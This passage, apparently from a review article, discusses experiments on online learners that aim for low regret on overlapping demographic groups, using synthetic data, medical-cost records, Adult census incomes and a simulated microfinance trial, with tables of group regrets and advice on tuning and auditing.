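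Ling and Ziani also warn against adding up the regrets of overlapping groups, because this counts some people more than once. The sign of each regret matters too, but their table of final results seems to list only the size. For the same simulation, it lists a group regret of 351,138 for the separate-intersection method and 188,865 for the group-blind baseline, so the best method looks like the worst. The plots show that the first number is negative.

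### Sorting the data

A random shuffle mixes the groups evenly, which favors a learner that uses one model for everyone. Acharya and colleagues therefore repeated each synthetic experiment with all the red people first, then all the green people.

| Outcome rule and group | Baseline, shuffled | Baseline, sorted | Algorithm, shuffled | Algorithm, sorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, red | 14.8 | 0.6 | −1.8 | −15.5 |
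| Mean, green | 10.0 | 24.1 | −14.1 | −2.6 |
| Fixed order, red | 112.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 | −57.1 |
| Fixed order, green | 75.9 | 187.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The baseline first learns a model for red people and then applies it to green people, so nearly all the regret is on the green group. Under the fixed order, its loss on green people is about 216, more than seven times that of their best linear model. The overall regret is still about 1, so it doesn't reveal the problem. The algorithm's regret on green people barely changes, because the learner for the green group is not trained on red people.

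With the mean rule, sorting also affects the algorithm's results, improving them for red people and worsening them for green ones. This is likely because the circle learner receives only red circles at first and fits them closely, then has to adjust when green circles arrive.

A designer can compare the learner's regret on each group in the real order of arrival with its regret on random shuffles of the same data. If regret on a group is much higher in the real order, the population or its outcomes probably changed over time, and a learner that discounts old data may do better.

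### Medical costs and incomes

The first real data set contains the medical costs of 1,338 people, scaled between 0 and 1. Acharya and colleagues define 11 overlapping groups by age, sex, smoking and body mass index.

| Group | Members | Baseline's regret | Algorithm's regret | Loss of best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 35 or under | 574 | 0.55 | −1.58 | 5.40 |
| Age 36 to 50 | 408 | 0.38 | −0.97 | 3.34 |
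| Over 50 | 356 | 0.44 | −0.64 | 3.13 |
| Underweight | 20 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Healthy weight | 225 | 1.59 | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Overweight | 386 | 1.55 | 0.43 | 1.84 |
| Obese | 707 | 3.42 | 1.25 | 3.65 |
| Smokers | 274 | 5.06 | 1.47 | 0.90 |
| Non-smokers | 1,064 | 1.70 | 0.73 | 5.57 |
| Men | 676 | 0.65 | −1.75 | 6.11 |
| Women | 662 | 0.59 | −1.57 | 5.88 |
| Everyone | 1,338 | 1.13 | −3.43 | 12.10 |

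Over the 12 rows, the best linear model's loss averages about 4.1, and the algorithm's loss averages about 1.9 less than the baseline's. On the whole population, the algorithm reduces the baseline's loss by about a third. I find this the more convincing test because a separate learner for each combination of groups would be impractical here, with about 28 people in each of 48 combinations.

The difference is clearest for smokers. The baseline's loss on them is 5.96, the algorithm's is 2.37 and the best linear model's is 0.90. The baseline can add a fixed amount to every smoker's predicted cost, so its high loss suggests that other features, such as age or weight, affect smokers' costs differently than they affect nonsmokers' costs. Sorting the data by age changed little. The regrets on smokers were then 5.05 for the baseline and 1.35 for the algorithm.

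Part of the regret for the 20 underweight people comes from the benchmark fitting noise. The benchmark is a linear model with about 11 free coefficients in this group, enough to fit 20 people closely by chance.

The second real data set, Adult, contains census records of 49,531 people, and the task is to predict their income. The 12 groups depend on age, education, sex and race. Averaged over the groups and the whole population, the best linear model's loss is about 568, and the algorithm's loss is only about 14 below the baseline's. Acharya and colleagues explain that the groups' best models are similar, so one model serves everybody fairly well.

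| Group | Members | Baseline's regret | Algorithm's regret | Loss of best linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 42,441 | 14.67 | −17.42 | 1,325.50 |
| Black | 4,694 | 6.16 | 2.79 | 94.58 |
| Asian or Pacific Islander | 1,519 | 5.82 | 4.66 | 55.05 |
| American Indian or Eskimo | 471 | 3.55 | 3.48 | 9.04 |
| Other | 406 | 3.28 | 3.21 | 7.50 |
| Everyone | 49,531 | 18.25 | −18.51 | 1,506.92 |

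The two smallest groups show no measurable gain. The differences of 0.07 are well within the variation between shuffles, and the algorithm's loss on each group is about 40% above that of the best linear model. The variation between shuffles also understates the uncertainty, because every shuffle contains the same people. Resampling the people would better show how the results might differ in another population.

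Acharya and colleagues also ran the algorithm without a learner for the whole population, and the results hardly changed. On medical costs, for example, overall regret went from −3.43 to −3.49. But each data set has groups that divide the population without overlap, such as the three age groups, and low regret on all of those implies fairly low regret overall. So the test doesn't show that a designer can safely leave this learner out when no such division exists.

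### Tuning when some groups are small

Most learners have settings to tune, and a designer has to choose whether to tune them to minimize the total loss or the loss on the worst group. Zhang and colleagues compared the two aims in simulations on fixed data sets, using Prepend, Shaky Prepend, a variant called Group Prepend that accounts for group size without adding noise, and a sleeping-experts method. They built the data so that the two aims conflict, because correcting the predictions for one group lowers the total loss but harms a smaller group that overlaps it.

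With 26,000 training points, tuning for total loss or for the worst group's loss generally improved the loss being tuned for. But tuning the sleeping-experts method for the worst group helped that group only slightly and raised total loss substantially. With 260 points, tuning for the worst group was unreliable, and it increased the sleeping-experts method's loss on that group. Zhang and colleagues advise tuning for the loss that matters if there is enough validation data, and for total loss if there isn't.

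Suppose an auditor monitors a learner whose true error rate is 10% on each of 1,000 separate groups of 100 members each. By chance alone, the worst group will show an error rate of about 20%. The auditor should therefore check that group again on later arrivals before changing the learner.

The other simulations give some practical guidance on patching. In the test with 120 training points described earlier, the sleeping-experts method and the original Prepend did worse than both Group Prepend and Shaky Prepend. Another test had 200 points and an outcome that jumped at unknown places. The designer supplied 420 overlapping intervals as groups, and all four methods found the jumps reasonably well, although noise sometimes led Group Prepend to choose intervals that were too narrow.

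For numerical predictions, Zhang and colleagues also tried moving only halfway toward each patch's prediction. Using validation data to choose between half and full steps lowered both the total loss and the worst group's loss. This change is easy to try, although it doesn't improve the theoretical bound.

### Larger families and real systems

The experiments by Acharya and colleagues all use linear models, reveal every outcome, and have at most 12 groups besides the whole population. They don't show how well the method works with thousands of groups or with neural networks as the groups' learners.

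Later experiments extend the range of tasks more than the number of groups. Noarov and colleagues used data on 2,961 clients of an Egyptian microfinance organization to simulate a trial in which the program chooses each person's chance of receiving a new insurance product, aiming to estimate the product's effect as precisely as possible. Their sleeping-experts design had lower regret than two designs that ignore groups, both overall and on two large overlapping groups. But they defined those groups using each client's outcomes both with and without the product, which no real trial could observe. They acknowledge this and present the result as an illustration of what good group information could achieve.

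None of these experiments involves a deployed system or tests the oracle-based methods for families too large to list. Checking such a method would be difficult because step 2 of the procedure requires a best hypothesis for every group. An auditor could instead fit hypotheses for a random sample of groups and use a heuristic to search for a group on which some rule beats the learner. If the search finds one and the rule still beats the learner on later arrivals from that group, the problem is real. If the search finds nothing, the heuristic may still have missed a badly served group.
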